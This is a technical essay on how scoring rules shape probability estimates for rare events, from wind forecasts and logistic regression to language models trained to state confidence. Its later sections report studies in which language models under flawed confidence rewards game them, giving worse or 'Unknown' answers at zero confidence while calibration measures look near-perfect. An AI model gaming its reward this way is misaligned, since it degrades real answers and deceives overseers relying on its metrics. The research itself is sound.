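Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence on what happens when developers train an imperfect model with extra weight on extremes. The wind study by Wessel and colleagues used forecasts for 124 UK weather stations, made 48 hours ahead. The Met Office runs its weather model 18 times with slightly different starting conditions, and a simple statistical model turns the average and spread of the results into a probability distribution for the wind speed. This distribution always has one of two fixed bell-like shapes, cut off at zero, so it can't match the true distribution exactly.

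They trained the model on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested it on the following 15 months. The standard training score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score that covers every wind-speed threshold. The alternative, also proper, counted only high thresholds, such as those in the top 10% of winds at each station.

Training on the top 10% of winds improved forecasts of those winds by 1.3% on average, and by up to 2.5% in some groups of stations. But it made forecasts over the whole range of winds worse by 3.6% with one bell shape and 2.9% with the other. Groups of stations that gained more on extremes tended to lose more overall.

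Developers can reduce that loss without giving up most of the gain. Wessel and colleagues trained on the ordinary score plus 20 times the weighted one. With the first bell shape, this kept nearly all the improvement on strong winds and cut the overall loss from 3.6% to 1.6%. Averaging the forecasts of two separately trained models also worked well, with 60% of the weight on the model trained on the ordinary score.

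They also trained the model on the log score, and it did worse than when trained on the CRPS, both overall and on strong winds. This is evidence against assuming that the log score's heavy weight on the tails will improve forecasts of extremes. But the comparison isn't neutral, because the tests used the CRPS and its weighted version, which favour models trained on similar scores.

A more obvious way to emphasize extremes is to multiply the loss whenever an extreme outcome occurs. Wessel and colleagues tried a version of this that other researchers had proposed for rainfall. It improved the CRPS by 26% on the days with the strongest winds. But the model predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether strong winds would occur was 18% worse.

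Multiplying the loss by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score improper, so the true probability is no longer the best report. For a yes-or-no event with true probability q, counting each failure k times makes the best report kq/(kq + 1 − q). If a developer counts each plant failure ten times and the true risk is 1%, the best report is 9.2%. A proper score with a heavy tail weight also changes where a model that is too simple makes its errors, but the true probability still gets the best expected score if the model can produce it.

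Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested whether more flexible models would solve the problem. They used the same stations, forecasts made 72 hours ahead, and a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of winds exceed. The first model was simple, like the one in the earlier study. The second replaced its linear formulas with a neural network but kept the bell shape. The third was a neural network that generates 250 possible wind speeds, with no fixed shape for their distribution.

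All three types of model gave unreliable forecasts of extreme winds when trained on the CRPS alone. The researchers then added to the training score either the CRPS for thresholds above 12.5 or a direct penalty for poor tail calibration. Tail calibration is poor when the forecasts don't match the number or the strength of winds above 12.5. The table shows the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone, and negative values mean the forecasts got worse.

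| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Weighted score | 45 | −14 | −0.09 |
| Simple | Tail penalty | 65 | −187 | −4.77 |
| Network, fixed shape | Weighted score | 49 | 10 | −0.11 |
| Network, fixed shape | Tail penalty | 2 | −16 | −0.12 |
| Network, free shape | Weighted score | 49 | 1 | −0.15 |
| Network, free shape | Tail penalty | 57 | −42 | −0.98 |

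The simple model's overall calibration worsened by 187%, but it was good to begin with, so the deterioration was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in the tail. The weighted score seems the better choice here because it improved tail calibration by nearly half in every model and hardly affected the CRPS. In this test the networks benefited about as much as the simple model, although Buja and colleagues had expected flexible models to benefit less than simple ones from a specially weighted score.

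A simulation in the same paper shows that fitting a limited model with the log score can also make its tails unreliable. The model could only mix two ready-made forecasts, one well calibrated overall but not for the top 5% of outcomes, and the other well calibrated for the top 5% but not overall. After 100,000 simulated outcomes, fitting with the log score put 72% of the weight on the first forecast. The mixture had a lower average log loss (1.52) than either forecast alone (1.53 and 1.58), but it was poorly calibrated both overall and in the tail. A large enough tail penalty moved all the weight to the second forecast.

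The researchers also trained each type of neural network 100 times on the CRPS, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 fixed-shape networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were fairly reliable for extreme winds and others were badly wrong. A developer who looked only at the average score could not have told which ones were reliable.

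## How do gradient training and scarce data change the estimate?

Even a model flexible enough to report the right probability can miss it if training stops too soon or the data contain too few events. The score affects how fast such a model approaches the true probability, and the speeds differ very widely when probabilities are near zero.

### The size of each correction

Most models that estimate probabilities first compute a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. The logit is 0 for a probability of 50%, −4.6 for 1% and −6.9 for 0.1%. Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes the logit in small steps that reduce the loss. The size of each step is the slope of the loss multiplied by the learning rate, a number the developer chooses.

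Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under a proper score with weight w(p), the loss changes with the reported probability p at a rate of w(p)(p − y). The probability changes with the logit at a rate of p(1 − p), which is tiny near 0 and 100%. Multiplying the two rates gives the slope of the loss with respect to the logit. The right-hand columns show what each score multiplies p − y by.

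| Score | Slope | At 50% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | p − y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier | 2p(1 − p)(p − y) | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| Spherical | p(1 − p)(p − y)/r³ | 0.71 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

The log score's weight, 1/(p(1 − p)), cancels the p(1 − p) factor, so its correction depends only on the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome. If a plant fails after the model gave failure a probability of 0.1%, the log correction is about 500 times as large as the Brier correction and 1,000 times as large as the spherical one.

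The corrections after a safe year shrink by the same factors, so the balance between upward and downward corrections is the same under all three scores. The model still reaches the true probability if training goes on long enough.

### Rising from 0.1% and falling from 50%

The table shows how many steps a model needs if the true risk is 1%, the learning rate is 1 and each step averages the corrections over many similar plants.

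| Change in the report | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 0.1% | 700 | 50 million | 100 million |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 220 | 51,000 | 102,000 |
| 50% to 2% | 70 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

Raising a model's probability estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% takes about 230 times as many training steps under the Brier score as under the log score, and about 460 times as many under the spherical score as under the log score. An estimate that starts at one in a million barely changes under Brier or spherical, because the model's mistaken confidence makes every correction tiny.

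But a new model often starts near 50%, and then stopping early has the opposite effect. After 70 steps, all three models still overestimate the risk. The log model predicts 2%, while the Brier and spherical models, which learn more slowly, predict about 7% and 8%.

Both errors can occur in the same model. For the company with 900 plants at a 0.1% risk and 100 at 9.1%, training may stop when the model has learned only the average risk of 1%. If the model has a separate parameter for the dangerous plants, raising the predicted risk for those plants from 1% to 5% takes about 23 times as many steps under Brier as under log, and about 44 times as many under spherical as under log.

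### Learning rates and optimizers

Multiplying the learning rate by 500 to speed up Brier training would also multiply the corrections for cases near 50%, which could then overshoot so badly that training fails. For the same p − y, the correction at 50% is 250 times as large as at 0.1% under the Brier score and about 700 times as large under the spherical score, whatever the learning rate.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam adjust the step size for each parameter according to how large its recent gradients have been. If rare and common cases depend on the same parameters, this rescales their contributions by the same factor, so the imbalance between them remains. But if a rare type of case has its own parameters, Adam can make up for much of the imbalance.

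Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) demonstrated Adam's benefit for rare classes in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. In one test, they added about 10,000 artificial classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per digit, so that the rare classes made up half of the data. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves. They found the same pattern with rare and common words when they trained a small language model.

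Kunstner and colleagues used the log score throughout, so rarity can slow training even without the small corrections that the Brier and spherical scores produce. In a simplified model of their experiments, gradient descent's step for each class is proportional to the class's frequency, and a learning rate high enough for the rare classes makes training unstable on the common ones. Adam's steps depend much less on frequency. But they studied how fast the training loss fell, and a low training loss doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities on new cases.

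### Matching the overall event rate

If training does finish, the log score can guarantee that the average report matches the event rate in the training data. A logistic regression usually includes an intercept, a constant added to every logit. At the best fit, the corrections to the intercept sum to zero. Each log correction is p − y, so the reports must add up to the number of events, as Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) explain in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*. If 1% of the plants failed, the average report is exactly 1%. The same holds for a neural network with a constant in its last layer, as long as the developer adds no penalty that pulls the constant away from its best value.

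Training under the Brier score makes the terms 2p(1 − p)(p − y) sum to zero, where p is the reported probability and y is the outcome. Errors in reports near 50% therefore count for more than errors in reports near zero, and the average report can differ from the event rate if the model has the wrong form.

Suppose a company has 1,000 new plants, 1,000 middle-aged ones and 1,000 old ones, with failure rates of 1%, 1% and 10%. The model has an intercept and one parameter for age, so its logit must rise by the same amount from new to middle-aged as from middle-aged to old.

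| Score | New (true 1%) | Middle-aged (true 1%) | Old (true 10%) | Failures predicted (true 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.44% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 120 |
| Brier | 0.13% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 113 |

The Brier fit is more accurate for middle-aged and old plants, but it understates the risk at new plants almost eightfold and predicts too few failures overall. The log fit predicts the right total but understates the risk at new plants by more than half. The guarantee applies only to the average on the training data.

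### Too few events

Small samples cause errors even when the model has the right form and the developer trains it fully on the log score. King and Zeng (2001) warned political scientists about this in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. Researchers who study war often have huge data sets with very few wars. One example had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, but the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. King and Zeng argued that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, for two reasons.

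One is that a few events give a poor picture of the conditions in which events occur. If older plants fail more often, the youngest plant among five recorded failures will usually be older than the youngest plant that could have failed. The model therefore tends to draw the line between safe and dangerous plants at too high an age. For a simplified model in which only the intercept is unknown, King and Zeng give the approximate error in the logit as

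(f − 0.5) / (n f(1 − f)),

where f is the average probability and n is the number of cases. When events are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. Ten events lower the logit by about 0.05, which makes a small probability about 5% too low in relative terms. With two events, it is about 22% too low.

The other reason is that the usual calculation treats the fitted logit as if it were exactly right. Suppose the model's best estimate is 1%, but the logit could easily be one unit higher or lower. Those logits give probabilities of 2.7% and 0.4%, which average more than 1%. An unsure forecaster should report the mean of the possible risks, and the same reasoning applies here. King and Zeng correct for this uncertainty by adding (0.5 − p)p(1 − p) times the variance of the logit to the estimate p. With a standard error of one unit, a report of 1% rises to about 1.5%.

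In their simulations, the correction could matter even in large samples. With 20,000 cases and about 30 events, the corrected and uncorrected estimates differed by up to 1.8 percentage points. The inputs extended five standard deviations from the mean, however, so the largest gap may be for cases that hardly ever occur.

Allison (2012) argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the problem is having few events, not rarity itself. Twenty events in 1,000 cases are a problem, but 2,000 in 100,000 are not, although the rate is 2% in both. King and Zeng's formula supports this, since ten events produce nearly the same error in 1,000 cases as in 100,000.

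### Corrections that overshoot

King and Zeng's simulations suggest how logistic regression can underestimate rare events even though its average report is guaranteed to match the event rate. The intercept is too low, but the effect of the inputs is usually too strong, which compensates on average. As a result, the lowest reports are too low and the highest are too high. Puhr and colleagues found this pattern for standard logistic regression in all their simulations.

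They also found that popular corrections make the average predicted probability too high. Firth's method, for example, adds a penalty to the log loss that reduces the errors in the model's parameters. In the simplest case, this amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. If 5 of 100 plants in one group failed and 1 of 5 in another, standard logistic regression gives estimates of 5% and 20%. Firth's method gives 5.4% and 25%, which makes the average across all 105 plants 11.6% too high.

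Firth's method adds more of these imaginary events as the number of inputs grows, from about one with a single input to about 5.5 with ten. Puhr and colleagues simulated data sets of 3,000 cases with ten inputs and a 1% event rate. Firth's method overestimated the event rate by about 18%, and the correction that King and Zeng prefer overestimated it by about 36%. That correction also had the largest errors for individual cases in almost every setting, although it had the smallest in King and Zeng's own simulations. The number of inputs probably explains much of the disagreement, because King and Zeng's simulations used only one.

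Puhr and colleagues propose two repairs. One keeps the parameters from Firth's method except the intercept, which it resets so that the average report matches the event rate. The other labels the imaginary cases with an extra input, so that they no longer raise the reports for real ones. In the simulation with 3,000 cases and weak input effects, the typical error was 0.75 percentage points with the second repair and 0.84 with standard logistic regression.

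Ridge regression, which penalizes strong effects, did better still, with an error of 0.60 points. But in one of the paper's examples, it strongly overestimated small risks and underestimated large ones, because the penalty pulls every report towards the average. For a company with a few dangerous plants among many safe ones, this could be worse than a larger average error.

Some developers try to compensate for scarce events by counting each one more than once or by discarding non-events. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) argues that this adds no information about the few events. Either method also changes the best report, as outcome weighting did in the wind study. *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* (2025) tested a log loss that weights each class by the inverse of its frequency. With these weights, the best report for a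 case with average risk is 50%, however rare the event. The researchers accepted too many warnings of heavy rain because they thought failing to warn of it would do society more harm.

Discarding non-events is easier to undo. If a researcher keeps every event and a random 1% of the non-events, the odds in the sample are 100 times too high, so dividing the model's odds by 100 corrects them. King and Zeng recommend this design when data are expensive to collect, since it can save up to 99% of the variable costs.

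### Training the same network on different scores

No published experiment seems to have trained the same network on the log, Brier and spherical scores and then measured how accurate its probabilities were for events rarer than 1%. The closest comparisons either study rare events with fewer than three of these scores or use all three without examining the probabilities of rare events.

Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions*, trained 336 versions of a network, each with a different loss, to predict thunderstorms around Taiwan one hour ahead from satellite images. When the loss compared predictions with the original storm map pixel by pixel, neither the Brier nor the log version had any obvious defect. But when the researchers first filtered the map to keep only storm patterns of certain sizes, the Brier versions,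 unlike the log versions, gave storm probabilities below 5% almost everywhere. The Brier loss's small corrections near zero might explain this, but the researchers did not test whether they do.

A third kind of loss did best in 39 of the 40 sets of comparisons. Its pixel-by-pixel form divides the total squared error by the sum of all the squared predictions and outcomes. Predicting no storms anywhere then gets the worst possible score, but it gets a nearly perfect Brier score if storms are rare enough.

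*Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) compared several losses for rare classes, using pictures of deer and horses with as few as 2 rare cases per 1,000 common ones. A boosting loss identified the largest share of rare cases, 63.9%. At this ratio, networks trained with two of the other losses had Brier scores of about 0.22. A network that always gave the rare class a probability of zero would score about 0.002 if the test pictures had the same ratio, so the test probably contained similar numbers of each animal. In that case, the results provide little evidence about how accurately any of these networks would report a 0.2% risk.

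Other studies calculate the Brier score separately for cases where the event happened and cases where it didn't. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) did this for networks that diagnose medical conditions and found much higher losses for patients who had the condition. Giving those patients more weight in training reduced the loss for them but raised it for the other patients and on average. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites Wallace and Dahabreh, who concluded that models underestimate the probability of the rare class even when overall calibration looks good.

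To find out whether a model underestimates rare events, researchers need to group cases by the reported probability or by information available beforehand. A gap in loss between cases where the event happened and cases where it didn't isn't enough to show underestimation, because even a correct report of a small risk brings a heavy loss when the event happens.

For more common events, results are mixed and the differences can be small. Kline and Berardi (2005) report in *Revisiting squared-error and cross-entropy functions for training neural network classifiers* that the log score had practical advantages over squared error for estimating probabilities, although earlier research had found no appreciable difference. *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) trained two types of network on each of the log and Brier scores. Training on Brier instead of log improved the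 Brier score slightly, from 0.162 to 0.159 for one network and from 0.164 to 0.161 for the other, but both networks picked slightly fewer winners.

### Language models

Language models predict text one token at a time, and developers normally train them on the log score. The Brier and spherical scores need the probability of every possible outcome, which is impossible to calculate for whole sentences. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by scoring each token separately, which is feasible because a model's vocabulary has only tens of thousands of tokens.

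When Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models from scratch, models trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. The researchers suggest that the log score's larger corrections early in training may have helped. They also note that they used training settings other researchers had chosen for the log score, so the comparison may favor it.

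The sizes of the first corrections fit this ranking. If an untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, the log correction to the right token's logit is almost 1, the spherical correction is about 1/180, and the Brier correction is about 1/16,000. The spherical correction is larger than the Brier correction because the spherical score divides by the length of the probability vector, which is very small when the probability is spread evenly over so many tokens. An adaptive optimizer can enlarge corrections that are all equally small, so their initial size may be only part of the explanation.

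Brier and spherical worked better for fine-tuning, or further training, a model already trained with the log score. Shao and colleagues measured translation quality by BLEU, which compares a translation with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to German, switching to Brier or spherical late in training raised BLEU from 27.6 to 28.0 or 28.1, with the same total number of steps. The gain was larger when they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, to follow instructions. Its average BLEU over four translation tasks was 17.6 with the log score, 20.9 with Brier and 21.0 with spherical.

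But in the English-to-German experiment, the log score became much worse during this fine-tuning, while the Brier and spherical scores improved. This is probably because the model further lowered the probabilities of some words that already had low probabilities. Users may well prefer the translations, but a developer who wants reliable estimates of rare outputs should be wary of the method.

Shao and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to keep small probabilities from vanishing. In their example with 100 possible labels, the model should give one label 90.1% and each of the others 0.1%. The penalty for reporting 100% and zeros instead is infinite under the log score, about 0.01 under Brier and less than 0.0001 under spherical. Models trained on Brier or spherical could therefore largely ignore the small probabilities, so the researchers added a log penalty only for labels whose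 reported probability fell below the target. Average BLEU across ten languages rose from 33.8 to 34.5 for Brier and from 33.9 to 34.4 for spherical. This suggests that a developer can combine a bounded score with the log score's stronger corrections near zero, though BLEU doesn't measure whether the small probabilities were right.

Later work has applied squared error to other kinds of model. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) uses it to further train models that generate text through continuous vectors. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, describe a small model that chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each. They trained it on a mixture of the log and Brier scores, and favoured Brier partly because its penalty for rare, confident errors has a limit. However, including any share of the log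 score makes the mixture's penalty unlimited. When an event reported at 0.1% happens, the correction under an equal mixture is about half as large as under the log score alone, while under Brier alone it is about 1/500 as large.

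## What happens when a language model is rewarded for the probabilities it states?

A language model can state its confidence in an answer, for example by answering "Paris" and adding that it is 97% sure. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train it to state this confidence accurately. The model writes many answers, a program grades each one and assigns a reward, and training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward includes a proper score, then for any given answer the model's expected reward is highest when it states the true probability that the answer is right.

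The rare event here is an error in a confident answer. A model that states 99% confidence reports a 1% risk of error, so p is now the reported risk and q the true one. If a model states 99.9% confidence and 1% of such answers are wrong, it understates the risk tenfold, as the plant model did. Unlike the plant model, which had no influence on whether the plant failed, a language model writes the answer whose correctness it is forecasting. It can therefore raise its score by changing the answer, sometimes for the worse.

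### Subtracting the Brier loss from a reward for correctness

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and stating doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier loss from this reward. If c is the stated confidence, the model earns

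right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

A model that is right with probability c, and states that probability, receives an average reward of c². This rises with c, so finding an answer that is more likely to be right always increases the average reward.

The log score doesn't have this property. Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% earns an average of 0.36 with the Brier loss, but 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 with the log loss. Under the log loss, the model could do better by writing nonsense and stating a confidence close to zero, which earns almost exactly 0 because the stated confidence is accurate. Nonsense earns more whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

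A larger reward for correctness would shrink this range but not remove it, because the log loss for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues point out that a bounded proper score works if the reward for correctness is large enough. The spherical score is bounded, so it qualifies, though their main experiments use the Brier score.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answers. For comparison, they trained the model for correctness alone, then trained separate classifiers to estimate the chance that each answer was right, one with the log score and another with the Brier score.

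The table gives results on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. The researchers calculated the calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, measuring the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
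|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, log classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness only, Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.33 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier loss barely reduced accuracy and made the stated confidence far more reliable, even compared with the classifiers, which require running a second large model. On the other tasks, training for correctness alone left the model worse calibrated than it was before training.

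The log classifier generalized better than the Brier classifier. On the other tasks it had the lower Brier loss, 0.27 against 0.32, although the Brier classifier had been trained on that loss. This favours the log score, but we can learn very little from it about rare errors. A calibration error of 0.24 is an average gap of 24 percentage points. A model that was right 99% of the time and always stated 99.9% would understate its risk of error tenfold, but its calibration error would be only 0.009, lower than any in the table.

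### Fixing the answer first

A developer can also keep the log score but stop it from affecting the answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model write its answer first, then treated that answer as part of the question and rewarded only the confidence it stated next. Training no longer changed how the model answered, so it could not raise the reward by making the answers worse.

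Researchers trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions, rewarding it based on the probabilities it stated. Its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Without further training, its calibration error also fell on medical exam questions, from 0.45 to 0.11, but not on a test of common sense. This method doesn't teach the model to answer more accurately, so a developer who wants that as well as better calibration has to train twice.

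Bani-Harouni and colleagues clipped confidence at 0.1% and 99.9% to keep the log loss finite. (Their printed formula applies only the lower limit, which would make the loss infinite for a wrong answer at full confidence, but their description includes both.) They acknowledge that the model then has no incentive to distinguish probabilities beyond these limits, but argue that the effect is negligible if the limits are close enough to 0% and 100%.

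Their confidence scale matters much more. The model could state only a whole number from 0 to 10, so 9 stands for 90% and 10, after clipping, stands for 99.9%. Under the log score, the model should choose 10 over 9 whenever its risk of error is below about 2.2%. At a 1% risk, for example, the expected loss is 0.070 for 10 and 0.127 for 9. A user who sees a 10 therefore can't tell whether the risk of error is one in 50 or one in a million.

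### When a reward can be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out exactly which rewards favour deliberately bad answers. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability c, and says so, earns

c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c).

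When c rises slightly, the expected score changes at a rate of f(c) − g(c), the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one, because the other terms in the slope cancel under a proper score. Better answers therefore raise the expected score as long as a right answer scores higher than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. Under a proper score, as confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises, so the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence. A developer therefore needs to check only that a right answer stated with zero confidence scores at least as high as a wrong one.

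The reward that Damani and colleagues propose never gives a right answer less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence, though at zero confidence both receive 0. If the Brier loss counts double, a right answer at zero confidence receives −1 and a wrong one still receives 0, so the reward no longer meets this condition. With the log loss in place of the Brier loss, the right answer receives minus infinity.

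Tan and colleagues then tested whether models learn to exploit these flaws during training. They used three small models, Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Google's Gemma 4 (E2B), and rewarded the answer and the confidence together. They used four datasets: HotpotQA, a modified version like the one above, and two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath. In the modified HotpotQA, questions were labelled easy if both relevant paragraphs were present, medium if one was missing and hard if both were missing. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 after training.

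| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness minus log | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Correctness minus 0.188 × log | 63% | 42% | 21% | 53% |

Both flawed rewards reduced accuracy, with the largest relative drop on the hard questions. This fits the theory, in which a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of being right is below 50% with the doubled Brier loss, or below about 65% with the log loss. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

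Some users might welcome that reply when both relevant paragraphs are missing. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should then abstain or guess with low confidence. But the model had everything it needed on the easy questions and still got four out of five wrong under the log reward.

The flawed rewards did not always do damage. On the unmodified HotpotQA, accuracy was about 65% under both of them, compared with 66% when only correctness was rewarded. On BigMath, the log reward lowered accuracy only from 67% to 63%, and the doubled Brier reward had no clear effect. The condition therefore identifies dangerous rewards but doesn't predict whether a particular training run will go wrong.

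Calibration measures won't reveal the problem either. When the researchers trained the model on BigMath with the log score alone and no reward for correctness, its accuracy fell to 0.01%. Its calibration error was 0.005, by far the lowest of any model trained on that dataset, because it stated almost no confidence in answers that were almost always wrong. Training with the Brier score alone gave the same result.

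### A hybrid of the log and Brier scores

The log score's loss is unlimited both for a right answer given with almost no confidence and for a wrong answer given with almost full confidence. Only the first of these losses causes the gaming, since the second, which applies to the rare event at issue here, only makes wrong answers less attractive. A developer could therefore keep the log score's heavy penalty for confident errors and soften the penalty at low confidence.

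Tan and colleagues tested a reward of this kind, which they credit to earlier work by Sean Wu and others:

right answer: c

wrong answer: c + ln(1 − c)

At zero confidence, both kinds of answer earn 0, so the reward passes the test. At high confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer is almost as large as under the log score and has no upper limit. At low confidence, the reward is close to half the Brier version.

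The formula comes from an imaginary quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least t. A model that states a confidence of c in effect answers every quiz with a t below c. Averaging its points over all values of t between 0 and 1 gives the hybrid reward. The heavy penalty for confident errors comes from the quizzes with t near 1. At t = 99%, for example, a wrong answer loses 99 points.

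The hybrid is a reward of 1 for correctness minus the loss with a tail weight of 1/p that Elliott and colleagues describe, where p is the reported risk of error. If the true risk of error is 1%, reporting 0.1% has an expected penalty of 0.0140 under the hybrid, almost the same as under the log score.

With the hybrid reward, Qwen 2.5 reached 61%, 40% and 19% on the easy, medium and hard questions of the modified HotpotQA, slightly below the Brier version. On DeepMath's easy questions it reached 33%, compared with 51% for Brier. Gaming the reward can't explain this, since the hybrid always favours better answers.

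The hybrid reward may favour right answers too weakly when the questions are hard. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.016 under the hybrid, 0.03 under Brier and 0.1 under correctness alone. The large penalties for confident errors may also have obscured that small gain early in training, when models tend to be overconfident. On the scale used in these experiments, a wrong answer at full confidence earned −4.3 under the hybrid and −0.99 under Brier.

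### Over- and underconfidence

Tan and colleagues also arranged their rewards on a spectrum, according to how heavily they penalize overstating confidence compared with understating it by the same number of percentage points. Rewards at one end penalize overstating less, the hybrid at the other end penalizes it more, and Brier, in the middle, penalizes both equally. The plain log score would not fit on this spectrum, because it penalizes overconfidence more above 50% and underconfidence more below 50%.

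The trained models mostly followed the predicted order. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5's average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 percentage points when the reward depended only on correctness, and by 18 points under the most lenient of the rewards that tolerate overconfidence. The gap was 2.4 points under Brier and 0.5 points under the hybrid. However, a reward that should have produced slightly more confidence than the hybrid left the model 4 points underconfident. Qwen 3 did not follow the order on DeepMath, where many of its outputs had an invalid format.

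The easy third of BigMath comes closest to a test on rare errors, because the model got only about 5% of these questions wrong. The average risk of error it reported on them can be calculated from its accuracy and average confidence.

| Reward | Share of answers wrong | Average reported risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 4.6% | 0.55% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| Hybrid | 4.9% | 15.0% |

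Training for correctness alone led Qwen 2.5 to understate the risk eightfold, and both of the other rewards led it to overstate the risk roughly threefold. The overstatement isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers called a problem easy if another model usually solved it, and Qwen 2.5 didn't have that information. A model that can't fully separate easy problems from hard ones should report a risk between the risks for the two groups. Still, the hybrid's extra weight on small risks made no visible difference here.

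The hybrid's bias towards caution also depends on measuring errors in percentage points. When an overestimate and an underestimate are off by the same ratio, the hybrid penalizes the overestimate more, as the log score does. For example, if the true risk of error is 1%, reporting 10% has an expected penalty of 0.067, almost five times the penalty for reporting 0.1%.

### What a confidence scale leaves out

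The last row of the accuracy table, where the log loss is multiplied by 0.188, shows that developers can use the log score safely if they limit it. Tan and colleagues chose the multiplier to suit their scale. The model stated a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. The largest possible log loss is then ln 202, or 5.31, and multiplying it by 0.188 gives 1, the same as the reward for correctness. The model could game the reward only at confidences below 1/203, which the scale excludes. For other settings, they suggest clipping confidence at 1/203 and 202/203.

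This rules out any reported risk of error below about 0.5%. The whole numbers are coarser still, since a stated 100 counts as a 0.5% risk and a stated 99 as 1.5%. Under the log score, the best report for every true risk below 0.9% is 100. If a developer reads the numbers as ordinary percentages instead, the smallest nonzero risk the model can report is 1%. A user couldn't tell an error rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200, though over a million answers the first means 10 errors and the second 5,000.

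Preventing gaming doesn't require such a high floor. The hybrid shows that the upper limit on confidence plays no part in preventing it, and the lower limit can be much closer to zero if the multiplier is somewhat smaller. For a floor of e, the multiplier must be at most 1/ln((1 − e)/e), which is 0.145 for a floor of 0.1% and 0.072 for one in a million. A floor of one in a million is about 5,000 times lower than the original floor but requires a multiplier only 2.6 times smaller. The model would also need a way to express such probabilities, for instance by writing "1 in 50,000".

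Another option is to read the probability directly from the model's output layer, which isn't restricted to whole percentages. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) does this for a model that chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for decisions such as which office should handle a letter from a court. Both teams train with the sum of the log and Brier losses, since they know the right option for each training case.

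Antunes and colleagues say the Brier part keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. That seems doubtful, because the log part leaves the total loss unbounded, as it does in the mixture that Cheng and colleagues used.

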